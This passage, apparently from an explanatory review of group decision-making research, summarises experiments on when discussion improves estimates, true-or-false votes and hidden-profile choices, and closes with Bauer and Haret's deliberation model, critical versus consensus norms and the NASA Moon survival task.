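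Yet one group's answer was no better than the average of five independent estimates, and two groups' combined answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion beat the same people's independent answers only when the researchers combined the answers of at least three groups. An ordinary meeting has only one group, so it may not gain this advantage.

The error-and-variance identity helps to explain the difference. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. One group might settle on a figure well above the truth and another on one well below it. Averaging across groups cancels errors in opposite directions, whereas a single group keeps its shared error. Navajas and colleagues confirmed this by sampling the revised individual estimates in two ways. The error of the average was 26% lower when each estimate came from a different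 group than when whole groups supplied the estimates. An organisation consulting twenty people could therefore hold four separate discussions and average the results, which keeps some of the independence that a single meeting would destroy.

In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, Navajas and colleagues asked participants how they had reached agreement. Participants gave sharing arguments and reasoning together an average rating of 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Following whoever sounded confident scored between 6 and 7, depending on the question, and averaging their estimates scored 5 or less. But people may not describe their own discussions accurately, and reasoning together is a more flattering account than following the most confident person.

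### Breaking a question into parts

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues recorded what groups said instead of relying on people's memories. Across three studies, they analysed 1,140 online discussions among residents of Argentina, who worked in groups of four and had up to five minutes per question. They distinguished two ways of reaching an estimate. A group can trade numbers, for example by dropping the extreme guesses for the height of the Eiffel Tower and averaging the other two. Or it can set its first guesses aside and break the question into parts, for example by assuming that the tower is about as tall as a building with 100 floors and that each floor is about 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres. Physicists call this second method a Fermi estimate.

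In the first study, with 125 groups, the groups' agreed answers had about 40% less error than their members' average first estimates. Single groups in the auditorium had not beaten their own averages. The online groups may have done so partly because they had five times as long to talk. Ten trained raters scored how much each discussion relied on breaking questions into parts and on exchanging numbers. Groups that broke questions into parts made smaller errors, and groups that exchanged numbers made larger ones, though both correlations were weak (−0.20 and 0.16). Members of the two kinds of group had been equally accurate before they talked, and longer discussions were not reliably better.

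To test whether the method caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 60 new groups to watch a video recommending one method or the other. The groups told to break the problem into parts made smaller errors (p = 0.039). Their agreed answers beat 73% of their members' first estimates, compared with 63% in the groups told to share and combine their numbers. The difference was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.61) included zero. Because every group received one of the two instructions, the study also cannot show whether the parts method helped or the instruction to share and combine numbers held groups back.

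In the third study, 160 people learned to break questions into parts. Half did so in groups, and half did so alone, writing out their reasoning. Both halves improved, but those in groups improved more. Phrases such as "too much" or "too little" were more common in the groups, and discussions with more of them led to smaller errors afterwards, which fits the idea that members caught one another's mistakes. But the main test compared individuals' final answers, which would also have become more accurate if members had only converged, so it is weaker evidence that a group would beat the average of four people who had each broken the question into parts alone.

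Breaking a question into parts probably helps because it gives people something they can check. A bare guess of 800 metres is hard to discuss, but if someone assumes that each floor of a building is 8 metres high, others can point out that this is more than twice the height of an ordinary room. The method makes a judgmental question partly demonstrable, which gives groups some of the advantage they have on logic puzzles. It can also fail in a way that exchanging estimates does not, because an error in one part carries through to the final answer. A group that agreed on 50 floors instead of 100 would arrive at 175 metres, even with a sensible estimate of 3.5 metres per floor.

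### Large groups

In a group of a hundred, most people cannot take part in one conversation, but they can talk to those sitting near them. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) recruited 1,958 visitors to science fairs in eleven French towns and formed 33 groups, the largest with more than 200 people. Each group worked on one problem. As in the smaller experiment in Lyon, people thought in silence before discussing it with their neighbours.

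On two logic and arithmetic problems, only 2 of 13 groups had a majority for the right answer after the silent period, but all 13 did after discussion. On one of them, the Paul and Linda problem, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84%. A vote without discussion would have failed in nearly every group, because most people had made the same mistake.

The other two problems with correct answers asked for estimates, and they show the difference between shifting the average and only reducing the spread. When asked how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building, which has 73, most people guessed far too low. During the discussion they raised their estimates without becoming more alike, and the average became more accurate in all six groups. The other question asked how many goals players scored at the 2010 football World Cup, where the answer is 145. Individuals' average error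 fell from 96 goals to 52, but the group average became more accurate in two groups and less accurate in the other two. The extreme guesses had moved inwards while the middle stayed about the same.

No group in the experiment stayed silent throughout, so some of the gain could have come from extra time to think. But estimates did not get closer to the truth during the silent phase, so time alone probably does not explain the improvement. Discussion never consistently made the averages worse, but the experiment had only ten groups and two estimation questions, so it could easily have missed cases where it does.

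### True-or-false questions

When people estimate a number, guesses that are too high and too low can average out to the right figure, even if nobody gave it. But a vote between true and false has no middle answer, so if most people are wrong, the majority answer is wrong too.

In *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025), 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh worked in groups of five to judge whether statements about history and politics were true. Some of the statements were claims by politicians that fact-checkers had assessed. Each group decided by majority vote and earned money for being right. Some groups could chat by text for up to three minutes before voting, while the others voted without communicating. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of students leaned toward the correct answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% did.

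| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, after chat | Group decisions correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |
| All | 52% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

Chat doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements but reduced it on easy ones, even though individual votes became more accurate on both. The groups did worse on easy statements because their members no longer voted independently. Individual accuracy on these statements was 77% without chat and 81% with it. With five independent voters, the majority would be right about 92% of the time at 77% each, which is what the silent groups achieved, and 95% of the time at 81% each. The groups that chatted got only 83%, about the same as one member, as one would expect if all five usually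 ended up voting the same way.

Losing independence helped groups on hard statements. When each person has only a 33% chance of being right, a majority of five independent voters is right about 20% of the time, which is worse than one person answering alone. Groups that agreed before voting avoided this loss, and the discussion also made their members more accurate.

The overall gain, from 53% to 60%, depends on the mixture of statements in the experiment. With more easy statements, chat could have lowered the average. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by difficulty in an exploratory analysis, because they could not know in advance which ones students would find hard. A real group faces the same problem, since a question can feel easy to five people who share a misconception about it.

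### When one person sways the group

People in a discussion rarely have equal influence. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that an informal discussion therefore behaves like a centralised network, in which one or a few people influence everyone else. They assume the group's average after a discussion is a weighted average of the members' first estimates, with more weight on those of influential members.

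Suppose that one of the four people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower counts for 40% of the group's answer, and the others for 20% each. If the influential person guessed 100 or 200, the group's answer falls from the simple average of 400 to 340 or 360, closer to the true 324. If that person guessed 500 or 800, it rises to 420 or 480. As a rough rule, discussion helps if the influential member's guess is on the same side of the average as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance of this is the share of members on that side, which here is half. The rule can fail because a very influential person can pull the group too far. If everyone adopted the guess of 100 metres, the group's answer would be further from the truth than the average is.

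To test this, Becker and colleagues recruited 4,000 people online and put them in groups of 20. Half of the groups discussed an estimation question by chat for three minutes. The other half saw one another's numbers over several rounds but could not talk. Discussion made the average estimate more accurate in 54% of groups, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. It helped 69% of groups when most members' initial estimates were on the same side of the average as the true answer, but only 40% when most were on the other side. The effect of exchanging numbers depended much less on where members started.

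Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the truth's side, and talkative people were almost no more accurate than anyone else. This supports the argument that influence is the mechanism. Becker and colleagues also tested this more directly, by checking whether starting positions mattered more in groups where a few people did most of the talking. The result was in the expected direction but well within what chance could produce, partly because the number of messages a person sends is a rough measure of their influence.

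These results seem to conflict with those of Burdea and Woon. When most members leaned towards the truth, discussion helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. The difference arises because the experiments compared discussion with different baselines. A majority vote is already right when most members are right, so discussion has little to add and can spread a mistake. But a few extreme guesses can pull an ordinary average away from what most people think, and discussion can then bring the group back towards the majority's view. In both experiments, the group behaved much as if it were following a member whose influence had little to do with how much they knew.

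Researchers disagree about whether centralised influence is generally harmful. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. An earlier experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola had found that exchanging numerical estimates improved them in networks where everyone had equally many connections. More accurate people in these networks changed their estimates less, so the others moved towards them. In star-shaped networks, where everyone saw one central person's answers, the effect depended on which side of the average that person's estimate was on. Becker and colleagues did not find the same overall benefit in their later experiment, but exchanging estimates did help in groups where the more accurate people held on to theirs.

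Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that no influence structure is best for every question. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence reduced error when the first estimates included a few extremely high ones, and increased it when the estimates were closer to a bell curve. Suppose five people guess that a tower is 150, 200, 250, 300 and 4,000 metres tall, which gives an average of 980. If one of them, chosen at random, became influential, the group's answer would improve four times out of five. But taking the median, 250 metres, would fix most of the problem without any discussion, so suppressing absurd guesses is not by itself a strong reason to hold a meeting.

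The distribution of the estimates is still a more practical guide than the share of people on the truth's side, because an organiser can see it without knowing the answer. If private estimates of a project's cost range from £1 million to £1.5 million, except for one of £90 million, the organiser has good reason to use the median or to ask the person who gave the outlier to explain it. That person may have added extra zeros by mistake, or may have found a problem with the site that nobody else knows about. Unlike a formula for combining the estimates, discussion can show which is the case.

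### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Following the most confident members helps a group only if confident people tend to be right. Suppose four people guess the height of the Eiffel Tower, which is 324 metres, and their guesses are 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. The average is 400 metres, an error of 76. If the people who guessed 200 and 500, the two most accurate guesses, are confident and count twice as much as the others, the average is 383 metres and the error falls to 59. If the people who guessed 100 and 800 are the confident ones, the average is 417 metres and the error grows to 93.

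Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, studied 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams answered numerical questions, such as distances between places and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate, but the actual effects were mixed. Discussion was more likely to beat the average of the members' first estimates in teams whose more accurate members had been more confident beforehand. They called this team-level property collective calibration. A team in which everyone is overconfident can still benefit, as long as its most accurate members are the most confident.

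This finding helps explain why the effects of discussion vary so much between experiments. On arithmetic problems, a person who has worked out the answer usually has good reason to feel sure, but on questions that invite a common misconception, people who hold it may feel just as sure as those who know better. Conversation can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people became more confident after seeing that others agreed with them, although the group had learned nothing. Asking people how confident they are is therefore more useful before they talk than afterwards.

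Calibration, like the share of people who favor the correct answer, is hard to use in advance because measuring it requires knowing the answers. A team that repeatedly makes the same kind of estimate could compare members' past confidence with the results, but a team facing a one-off decision has no such record and cannot tell whether its most confident member is also its best informed.

### Complex tasks

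Some answers can't be averaged. If three people each draw up a plan assigning students to rooms, the alternative to discussion is to choose one person's plan. Almaatouq and colleagues compared these approaches in their room-assignment experiment. In the easier version, participants had to place six students in four rooms under two constraints, such as a requirement that two particular students be neighbours. A harder version had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. There were 196 groups of three working together and 234 people working alone.

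At every level of complexity, the groups' plans were slightly better than those of a randomly chosen individual and slightly worse than those of the person with the best record on earlier problems. Working together saved no time on simple problems, but on the most complex ones the groups finished as quickly as the fastest individuals and achieved a higher score per minute than the most efficient individuals. Members could divide the work by moving different students at the same time.

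The gain in speed requires more labour, since a group of three that finishes in the same time as one person has used three times as much. Working together makes sense for a hospital that needs a staffing plan within the hour. It makes less sense for an office that could give the job to its best planner and free the other two for other work.

Other features of a task matter besides its complexity. In *The Task Space*, groups performed anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best of the same number of people working alone. A model that used many features of a task predicted these differences better than traditional task categories did. On creative tasks, for example, the groups' advantage depended on whether anyone could verify the answers.

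## Why do groups miss the best option when each member knows different facts?

Suppose three managers are choosing between two suppliers, A and B, and ten equally important facts bear on the choice. Six favour A and four favour B. All three managers know the four facts for B, but each fact for A is known to only one of them.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | A1, A2 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B, by 4 to 2 |
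| Manager 2 | A3, A4 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B, by 4 to 2 |
| Manager 3 | A5, A6 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B, by 4 to 2 |
| All three together | A1 to A6 | B1 to B4 | A, by 6 to 4 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts each member holds favour a worse option and only the pooled facts reveal the best one. They call a fact "shared" if everyone knows it before the discussion, and "unshared" or "unique" if only one member does. In a silent vote, every manager would choose B. They can find out that A is better only by telling one another what they know, so a meeting should be especially useful here.

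### The original experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students at Miami University to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths, B and C had four each, and each candidate had four weaknesses. In some groups, everyone read the full descriptions. In the others, each member read about only two of A's strengths but all of A's weaknesses, so most members started out preferring another candidate. Together, the four members still had all the facts, and the experimenters had warned them that their information might differ.

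When every member had the full descriptions, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups when the facts were divided among members. About 23% of the individuals in the divided condition had preferred A before the discussion, so the groups did no better than their average member. All seven groups that chose A in this condition included at least two people who had preferred it from the start, so there is no clear case of a group discovering A's merits by pooling facts.

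Stasser and Titus also tested the students' memory before and after the discussion. When the facts were divided among them, the students recalled more of the winning candidate's strengths after the discussion than before, though most of them had already read about these. They did not recall significantly more of the candidate's weaknesses, even though these were largely the facts that members could have told one another.

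"Best" here means the candidate with the most strengths, as rated by other students beforehand. A group that cared about one issue above all others could reasonably have chosen someone else. But the high success rate with full descriptions suggests that most people who knew all the facts would have chosen A.

### More talk and more unique facts

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) later combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*. They distinguished how much unique information a team discussed from how openly its members talked in general. Both correlated with better performance, at 0.50 for unique information and 0.32 for openness. These figures are corrected for imprecise measurement, which raises them slightly.

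In this analysis, teams that talked more openly tended to do better (a correlation of 0.32), although Medical Xpress (2009) reported it as showing that "talkier" teams are less effective. The analysis also shows that a team can talk a great deal without exchanging much that is new. Teams strongly favoured facts that everyone already knew (a correlation of 0.69 between a fact being shared and the discussion it received).

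Some of the link with openness may also come from how researchers measured openness. They often asked members afterwards how openly their team had communicated, and people who know that their team succeeded may remember its communication as more open than it was. Across the 72 studies, information sharing of either kind correlated at 0.51 with subjective ratings of performance but only at 0.21 with objective measures such as profit.

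A follow-up analysis of 94 studies by Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) found that teams working through technology exchanged more unique information than face-to-face teams but communicated less openly.

Another meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod in 2012, covered 65 hidden-profile studies. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that it found a correlation of 0.56 between decision quality and how much of their unique information groups pooled. The correlation with discussion focus, the extent to which groups concentrated their discussion on unique information, was only 0.25. The three managers could mention each of A's six strengths once and spend the rest of an hour on B. Their focus would be poor, but they would have pooled everything they needed to choose A. If they spent the hour discussing only A1 and A2, their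 focus would be perfect, but they would still lack four of the facts.

These are correlations, so they do not show that pooling facts caused the better decisions. A group with a member who already prefers A will probably hear more about A and also be more likely to choose it. But the pattern also appears when researchers examine the discussions themselves. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

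Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams exchanged more information when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. Teams whose members know different things tend to exchange less information, even though they have more to gain from it.

### Why the facts stay hidden

Shared facts are more likely to come up even if nobody is biased, because more people can mention them. Suppose each of the three managers independently mentions each fact they know with probability one half. A fact for B goes unmentioned only if all three leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875. Only one manager knows each fact for A, so it comes up with probability 0.5. On average, the discussion includes 3.5 facts for B and 3 for A.

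Each manager already knows two facts for A and needs to hear at least three of the other four to know more facts for A than for B. The chance of that is 5 in 16, or 31%. For an average discussion to include more facts for A than for B, each manager would have to mention more than about 63% of what they know.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) analysed video recordings of 116 groups. On average, the groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. They also repeated shared facts more often than unshared ones once someone had mentioned them.

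People also tend to mention facts that support their own preference. Stasser and Titus suggest that this is partly because a group expects its members to argue for the option they favour. The three managers all favour B, so each may see no reason to mention the points for A.

Groups may also decide by comparing preferences without discussing the facts. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, one group exchanged no information. Its members said which candidate they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped. In the experiment by Stasser and Titus, 47 groups had one candidate with more initial supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate.

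Hearing preferences early seems to do harm by itself. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which participants worked on a hidden profile after being told invented preferences for their fellow members. Only 28% solved it, compared with 61% of those who were told none. In a version with real groups, 40% solved the problem when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they exchanged preferences first. The participants given invented preferences had nobody to bargain with, so the preferences may have changed how they treated the facts.

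A group can also hear every fact and still choose wrongly, because people judge a fact more favourably when it fits what they already think. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates and had them read a record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged all the facts. Nobody had rushed to agree, yet participants hardly ever identified the best candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues explain that people accept facts that support their preference at face value and test opposing facts more critically. People also tend to find shared facts more credible, because other members can confirm them.

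In the suppliers example, suppose the managers share all the facts, but each gives only half weight to the four new ones because they conflict with a preference for B. Each manager then counts 2 + (4 × 0.5) = 4 for A and 4 for B, which is a tie. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that this bias would make almost half of groups fail even if they exchanged every fact.

This caution is sometimes reasonable. If only one person reports that a supplier has a good safety record, the others cannot check it against their own memory, and that person may be mistaken. But in a hidden profile, the facts that only one member knows matter most. Listeners may also give a fact more or less weight depending on the rank or reputation of the person who reports it.

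Discussion can then reinforce the bias. Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment in which people rated a discussion partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that confirmed their own preference. Such approval also led people to bring up more of these facts. A manager who mentions one of B's strengths may get nods from the others and go on to mention another.

These explanations call for different remedies. A longer meeting helps if facts stay hidden only because nobody has mentioned them yet, but it does little if members discount what they hear. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) propose in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that success on a hidden profile depends on how intensively, and with how much bias, the group discusses information and its members process it.

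### Disagreement before the discussion

If a group fails because everyone starts with the same wrong preference, prior disagreement might help. Stasser and Titus tested this by giving some groups facts that favoured B for two members and C for the other two. These groups did no better, with 12% choosing A, the best option, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's facts favoured B. But the facts did not reliably produce the intended preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups in the study started with the planned pattern of preferences.

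They therefore arranged the disagreement directly. Students in Munich played an airline's hiring committee and chose among four pilots. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the other three had four strengths and six weaknesses each. Everyone knew all the strengths of the weaker candidates, but each of their weaknesses was known to only one member, as were six of C's seven strengths. Each student therefore saw four strengths and two weaknesses for each weaker candidate, but three strengths and three weaknesses for C. In a pilot test, 87% of people with the full information chose C, compared with 11% of those with partial information.

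The students studied their information sheets, stated a preference and handed the sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups of three with particular combinations of preferences and told them that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Group before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Facts divided, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
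| Facts divided, members disagreed, nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts divided, members disagreed, one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member first preferred a wrong candidate. In 46 groups, members disagreed and nobody preferred C. A vote without discussion would have failed in all of them, so the 12 correct decisions (26%) came from discussion. The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), while the further gain from having one member who preferred C is much clearer (p = 0.001). It made no difference whether two members agreed against a third or all three preferred different candidates.

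Two different wrong opinions can help a group because people who disagree have to give reasons. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while the other groups talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. They also relied less on shared facts and on facts that supported the speaker's preference. The extra discussion brought out more information about candidate C, even when nobody had started by defending C. The design of the task probably helped too, because a student arguing against a colleague's candidate had reason to mention that candidate's weaknesses, which were unique facts.

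This benefit requires at least three options. If there are only two and members disagree, one side must already have the better one.

Groups with a lone supporter of C did surprisingly well, choosing it 62% of the time. Under a majority rule, the lone supporter would lose whenever the other two agreed, and if each member had an equal chance of prevailing, C would win a third of the time. The lone supporter had only a few of the relevant facts and so could not prove the case as someone can with a logic puzzle. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that the members built the proof together, adding facts until C was visibly the best. But the experimenters could not randomly assign people to prefer C. Someone who picked C from partial information may have judged the evidence more carefully than the others, and that could account for some of the groups' success.

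An organisation can use prior disagreement mainly when it is choosing people for a particular decision and knows their views in advance. A permanent board cannot change its members for every question, but it could assign someone to argue against the leading proposal or encourage a norm of critical discussion. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. They expected the benefit to be smaller on harder hidden profiles. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, each member had to argue for a different candidate. The groups exchanged more unique facts but did not make better decisions, perhaps because people playing a part have little reason to change their minds.

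### When discussion spoils a correct majority

In a hidden profile, members start out wrong and fail to correct themselves. When members know different facts, discussion can also lead a group that starts out right to make a mistake. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) analyses how this happens using a mathematical model of deliberation.

The model has two options, a and b, and a fixed set of facts, each of which favours one of them. Option a is better because more facts favour it. Deliberation then proceeds as follows:

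1. Each member draws the same number of facts at random and prefers the option that more of those facts support.
2. The group takes a majority vote.
3. Members who disagree with the result disclose all the facts they hold for their own side, apart from any that are already public. Members who agree with the result say nothing.
4. Everyone adds the disclosed facts to their own, decides again which option has more support, and votes again.
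5. The process repeats until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to disclose.

In Bauer and Haret's example, five facts favour a and four favour b, and three members hold three facts each.

| | Before discussion | After member 3 discloses two facts for b |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a, by 2 to 1 | b, by 3 to 2 |
| Member 2 | a, by 2 to 1 | b, by 3 to 2 |
| Member 3 | b, by 2 to 1 | b, by 2 to 1 |

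The group began with a correct majority and now unanimously supports the worse option. Members 1 and 2 never mentioned their facts favoring option a, because they were in the majority when the discussion began and had changed their minds by the time they would have needed to speak. Now that nobody disagrees, the discussion ends.

A larger group does not necessarily avoid the problem. Suppose again that six facts favour a and four favour b, and that each of a very large number of people knows three of the ten. Two-thirds will initially prefer a, so a silent vote would almost certainly be right. The remaining third will prefer b, and together they almost certainly know all four facts for b. Once they disclose these, everyone knows four facts for b and at most three for a, so the whole group switches to b.

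The general result depends on how many facts each person starts with. If this number is no greater than the total number of facts for the worse option, the probability that the group ends up wrong approaches 1 as the group grows. Bauer and Haret's theorem covers odd numbers of facts, which prevent initial ties. With 100 facts, 60 for a and 40 for b, a very large group behaves like this:

| Facts each person starts with | First vote | After one round | Final decision |
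|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | a | b | b |
| 41 to 63 | a | b | a |
| 69 or more | a | a | a |

In the middle row, most people switch to b once all 40 facts for it are disclosed, but a few still know more than 40 facts for a. These people are now the minority, so they disclose what they know and persuade the others to return to a. Stopping after one round would leave the group with the wrong answer. Bauer and Haret compare stopping there to Google Maps, where a business can reply to a customer's review but the customer cannot answer the reply.

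The theorem describes what happens as the number of people grows without limit, and the middle row can require extremely large groups. A person who starts with 41 facts will still prefer a after the first round only if all 41 favour a. The chance of that is about one in ten trillion, so even a group of everyone on Earth would probably include no such person. The group can be much smaller when the numbers are near the top of the range.

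The model's wrong decisions depend heavily on its assumption that only dissenters speak. If everyone disclosed their facts at the start, a large group would have all the evidence and choose option a. In the hidden-profile experiments, people on the winning side do talk, and they tend to mention facts that support their own preference. In the model, that would bring out the case for option a. Real discussions are therefore probably less likely to overturn a correct majority than the model implies. The assumption is more realistic for a meeting in which the chair announces the favoured option and asks only for objections.

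In the model, members also accept every fact they hear and give it full weight. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that real people can reject evidence or disclose it strategically. The experiments on biased judgement suggest that people often discount facts that conflict with their preferences. That tendency keeps a group from solving a hidden profile, but it would help protect a correct majority from one-sided objections.

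The result also depends on everyone drawing facts at random, with each fact equally easy to find. Bauer and Haret varied how easy the facts were to find in simulations where each person started with few facts. When all facts were equally easy to find, groups almost always ended up wrong. Groups did much better when the facts for option a were somewhat harder to find, so that a began with some supporters but not a majority. As dissenters, a's supporters disclosed their facts in the first round under the model's rules, which was usually enough to persuade the others.

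## Which shared norms of reasoning help a group decide well?

In Bauer and Haret's model, a group misses the right answer because members who agree with the majority keep their facts to themselves. A rule that everyone reports what they know, whichever side it favours, would prevent this. Such a rule is an epistemic norm rather than a personal habit, because members expect one another to follow it and disapprove when someone breaks it.

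### What the norms require

One norm that might help is to judge a proposal by the reasons for it, not by who made it, but the speaker's identity is sometimes evidence. If a nurse reports that a patient refused a tablet this morning, colleagues who were not in the room have to decide whether to trust the nurse's word. But if the nurse points out that the hospital's reference book warns against combining two drugs on the patient's chart, anyone can look it up, and the nurse's rank doesn't affect whether the point is right.

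Another norm is to report evidence against one's own view. The three managers choosing between suppliers needed this norm, since each preferred B but knew two facts that favoured A. However, a manager who mentions those facts weakens the case for their own choice.

Members can also expect one another to change their minds when they hear a better reason, and only then. Giving way just to end an argument breaks this norm as much as refusing to give way at all.

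The last candidate is to treat disagreement as information. If two colleagues read the same report and reach opposite conclusions, one may have noticed something the other missed. It is worth each asking what the other noticed, even though the other may turn out to be wrong.

These norms are easy to confuse with a norm of agreement, which treats unanimity as valuable in itself, and with loyalty to the group, which means protecting its members, its reputation and its past decisions. Suppose a hiring panel has almost settled on a candidate when one member remembers a serious complaint from the candidate's last job. Under a norm of reporting contrary evidence, the member mentions it, but under a norm of agreement the member stays quiet because a late objection would break the consensus. A loyal member might speak up to save the panel from embarrassment, or say nothing because the chair had personally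 recommended the candidate.

### Critical norms and consensus norms

Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, compared a norm of critical thought with a norm of maintaining consensus. According to Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, they induced the critical norm by having groups practise on a policy proposal that almost every participant disapproved of. The groups then worked on an adapted version of Stasser and Titus's task, in which members hold partly different facts. In both studies by Postmes and colleagues, the critical norm improved the groups' decisions and the consensus norm did not.

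Groups with the consensus norm also valued shared facts more highly than the critical groups did, and how highly members valued the facts predicted what the group decided. A fact that everyone already knows is useful to people who want to agree, because nobody will dispute it, while a fact that only one person knows can reopen a settled question. However, members' valuations were only correlated with the group's choice, so some members may have valued certain facts because those facts supported the option they already favoured.

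In the second study, the norms did not affect the decisions people made individually. This is some evidence that the norm worked through the way members dealt with one another, and that criticising a bad proposal had not simply made each person a more careful thinker.

The consensus norm failed to help, but the results do not establish that it does damage. The critical norm was also easy to adopt, because the participants were criticising a proposal they all disliked. Nobody had to find fault with a friend's idea or a manager's plan, so a group that learns to be critical in this way might still be less critical of its own members.

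### Knowing about a bias

Klocke tested whether groups decide better after learning how discussions go wrong. Each group was taught about one of two biases, the tendency to favour shared facts or the tendency to favour one's initial preference, and did an exercise that illustrated it. Trained groups discussed more information and showed less bias towards their initial preferences, but their decisions were no better.

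Klocke also found that decision quality was correlated with how individual members processed the information, not with what the group did in discussion. Earlier attempts to improve discussion by instruction had similarly uneven results. In three studies, members were told to hold back their preferences at first and concentrate on recalling the facts. Members brought up more facts in all three, but decisions improved in only one of the two studies that measured their quality.

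The norm of changing one's mind for a better reason is harder to follow than it sounds. Participants in the experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt who read every fact and still missed the best candidate may have been willing to change their minds but failed to recognise a better reason. A group member who does this breaks the norm without knowing it. Colleagues cannot easily tell, because someone who has weighed a fact unfairly sounds much like someone who has weighed it fairly and found it weak.

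The critical norm may have succeeded where the training failed because it changed how much members valued a colleague's facts, not only how many facts they mentioned. Practising criticism together may also work better than hearing an explanation of bias. But the two experiments used different tasks and participants, and neither compared the methods directly.

### Instructions for reaching consensus

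"Consensus" has a different meaning in a series of experiments that Jay Hall and W. H. Watson began in 1970. Participants imagined that their spaceship had crashed on the Moon and ranked 15 surviving items, such as oxygen, matches and a life raft, by importance for a trek to the mother ship. NASA staff supplied the correct ranking. Thompson (2021), in *The NASA Moon Survival challenge has so much more to offer*, describes the original study of 148 managers from small businesses. Some groups received ground rules for working through disagreements, and the others received only the task.

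In 1975, Nemiroff and King tested a short version of these rules, which Waugh (1996), in *The Joint Effects of Group Composition and Instruction in Consensus-Seeking*, reprints. Every member had to agree at least partly with an item's rank before it became part of the group's answer. Beyond that, members were to:

- approach the task through logic, and avoid arguing for their own rankings
- "avoid changing your mind only in order to reach agreement and avoid conflict"
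- avoid majority votes, averaging and trading one rank for another
- seek out differences of opinion and try to involve everyone
- see disagreement as a source of information that could lead to a better answer.

A group following these rules must reach agreement, but its members may not agree merely for the sake of it. The instructions are therefore closer to the critical norm of Postmes and colleagues than to their consensus norm, and they include versions of at least two of the epistemic norms.

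Nemiroff and King found that 72% of the groups with these instructions beat their best member, compared with 33% of those without them. Waugh repeated the test with 38 groups of four students, who ranked the items alone and then together. The error score is the total distance between a group's ranks and the correct ones.

| | With instructions (20 groups) | Without instructions (18 groups) |
|---|---|---|
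| Groups that beat their best member | 80% | 50% |
| Average error, adjusted for the best member's score | 31.1 | 36.9 |
| Average gain over the best member | 5.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Average number of votes taken | 0.06 | 4.26 |

Groups without instructions did about as well as their best member, much as Meslec's groups did on a similar survival task. Practice cannot explain the advantage of the instructed groups, because members of both kinds of group had already tried the puzzle alone. But with only 38 groups, the difference between 80% and 50% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.03 on a one-sided test for improvement). The evidence that average error fell is slightly stronger.

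Waugh also varied whether a group's members had similar or different personality types on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. This made no reliable difference to the scores, although among uninstructed groups, those with different types voted about seven times, while those with similar types voted once or twice.

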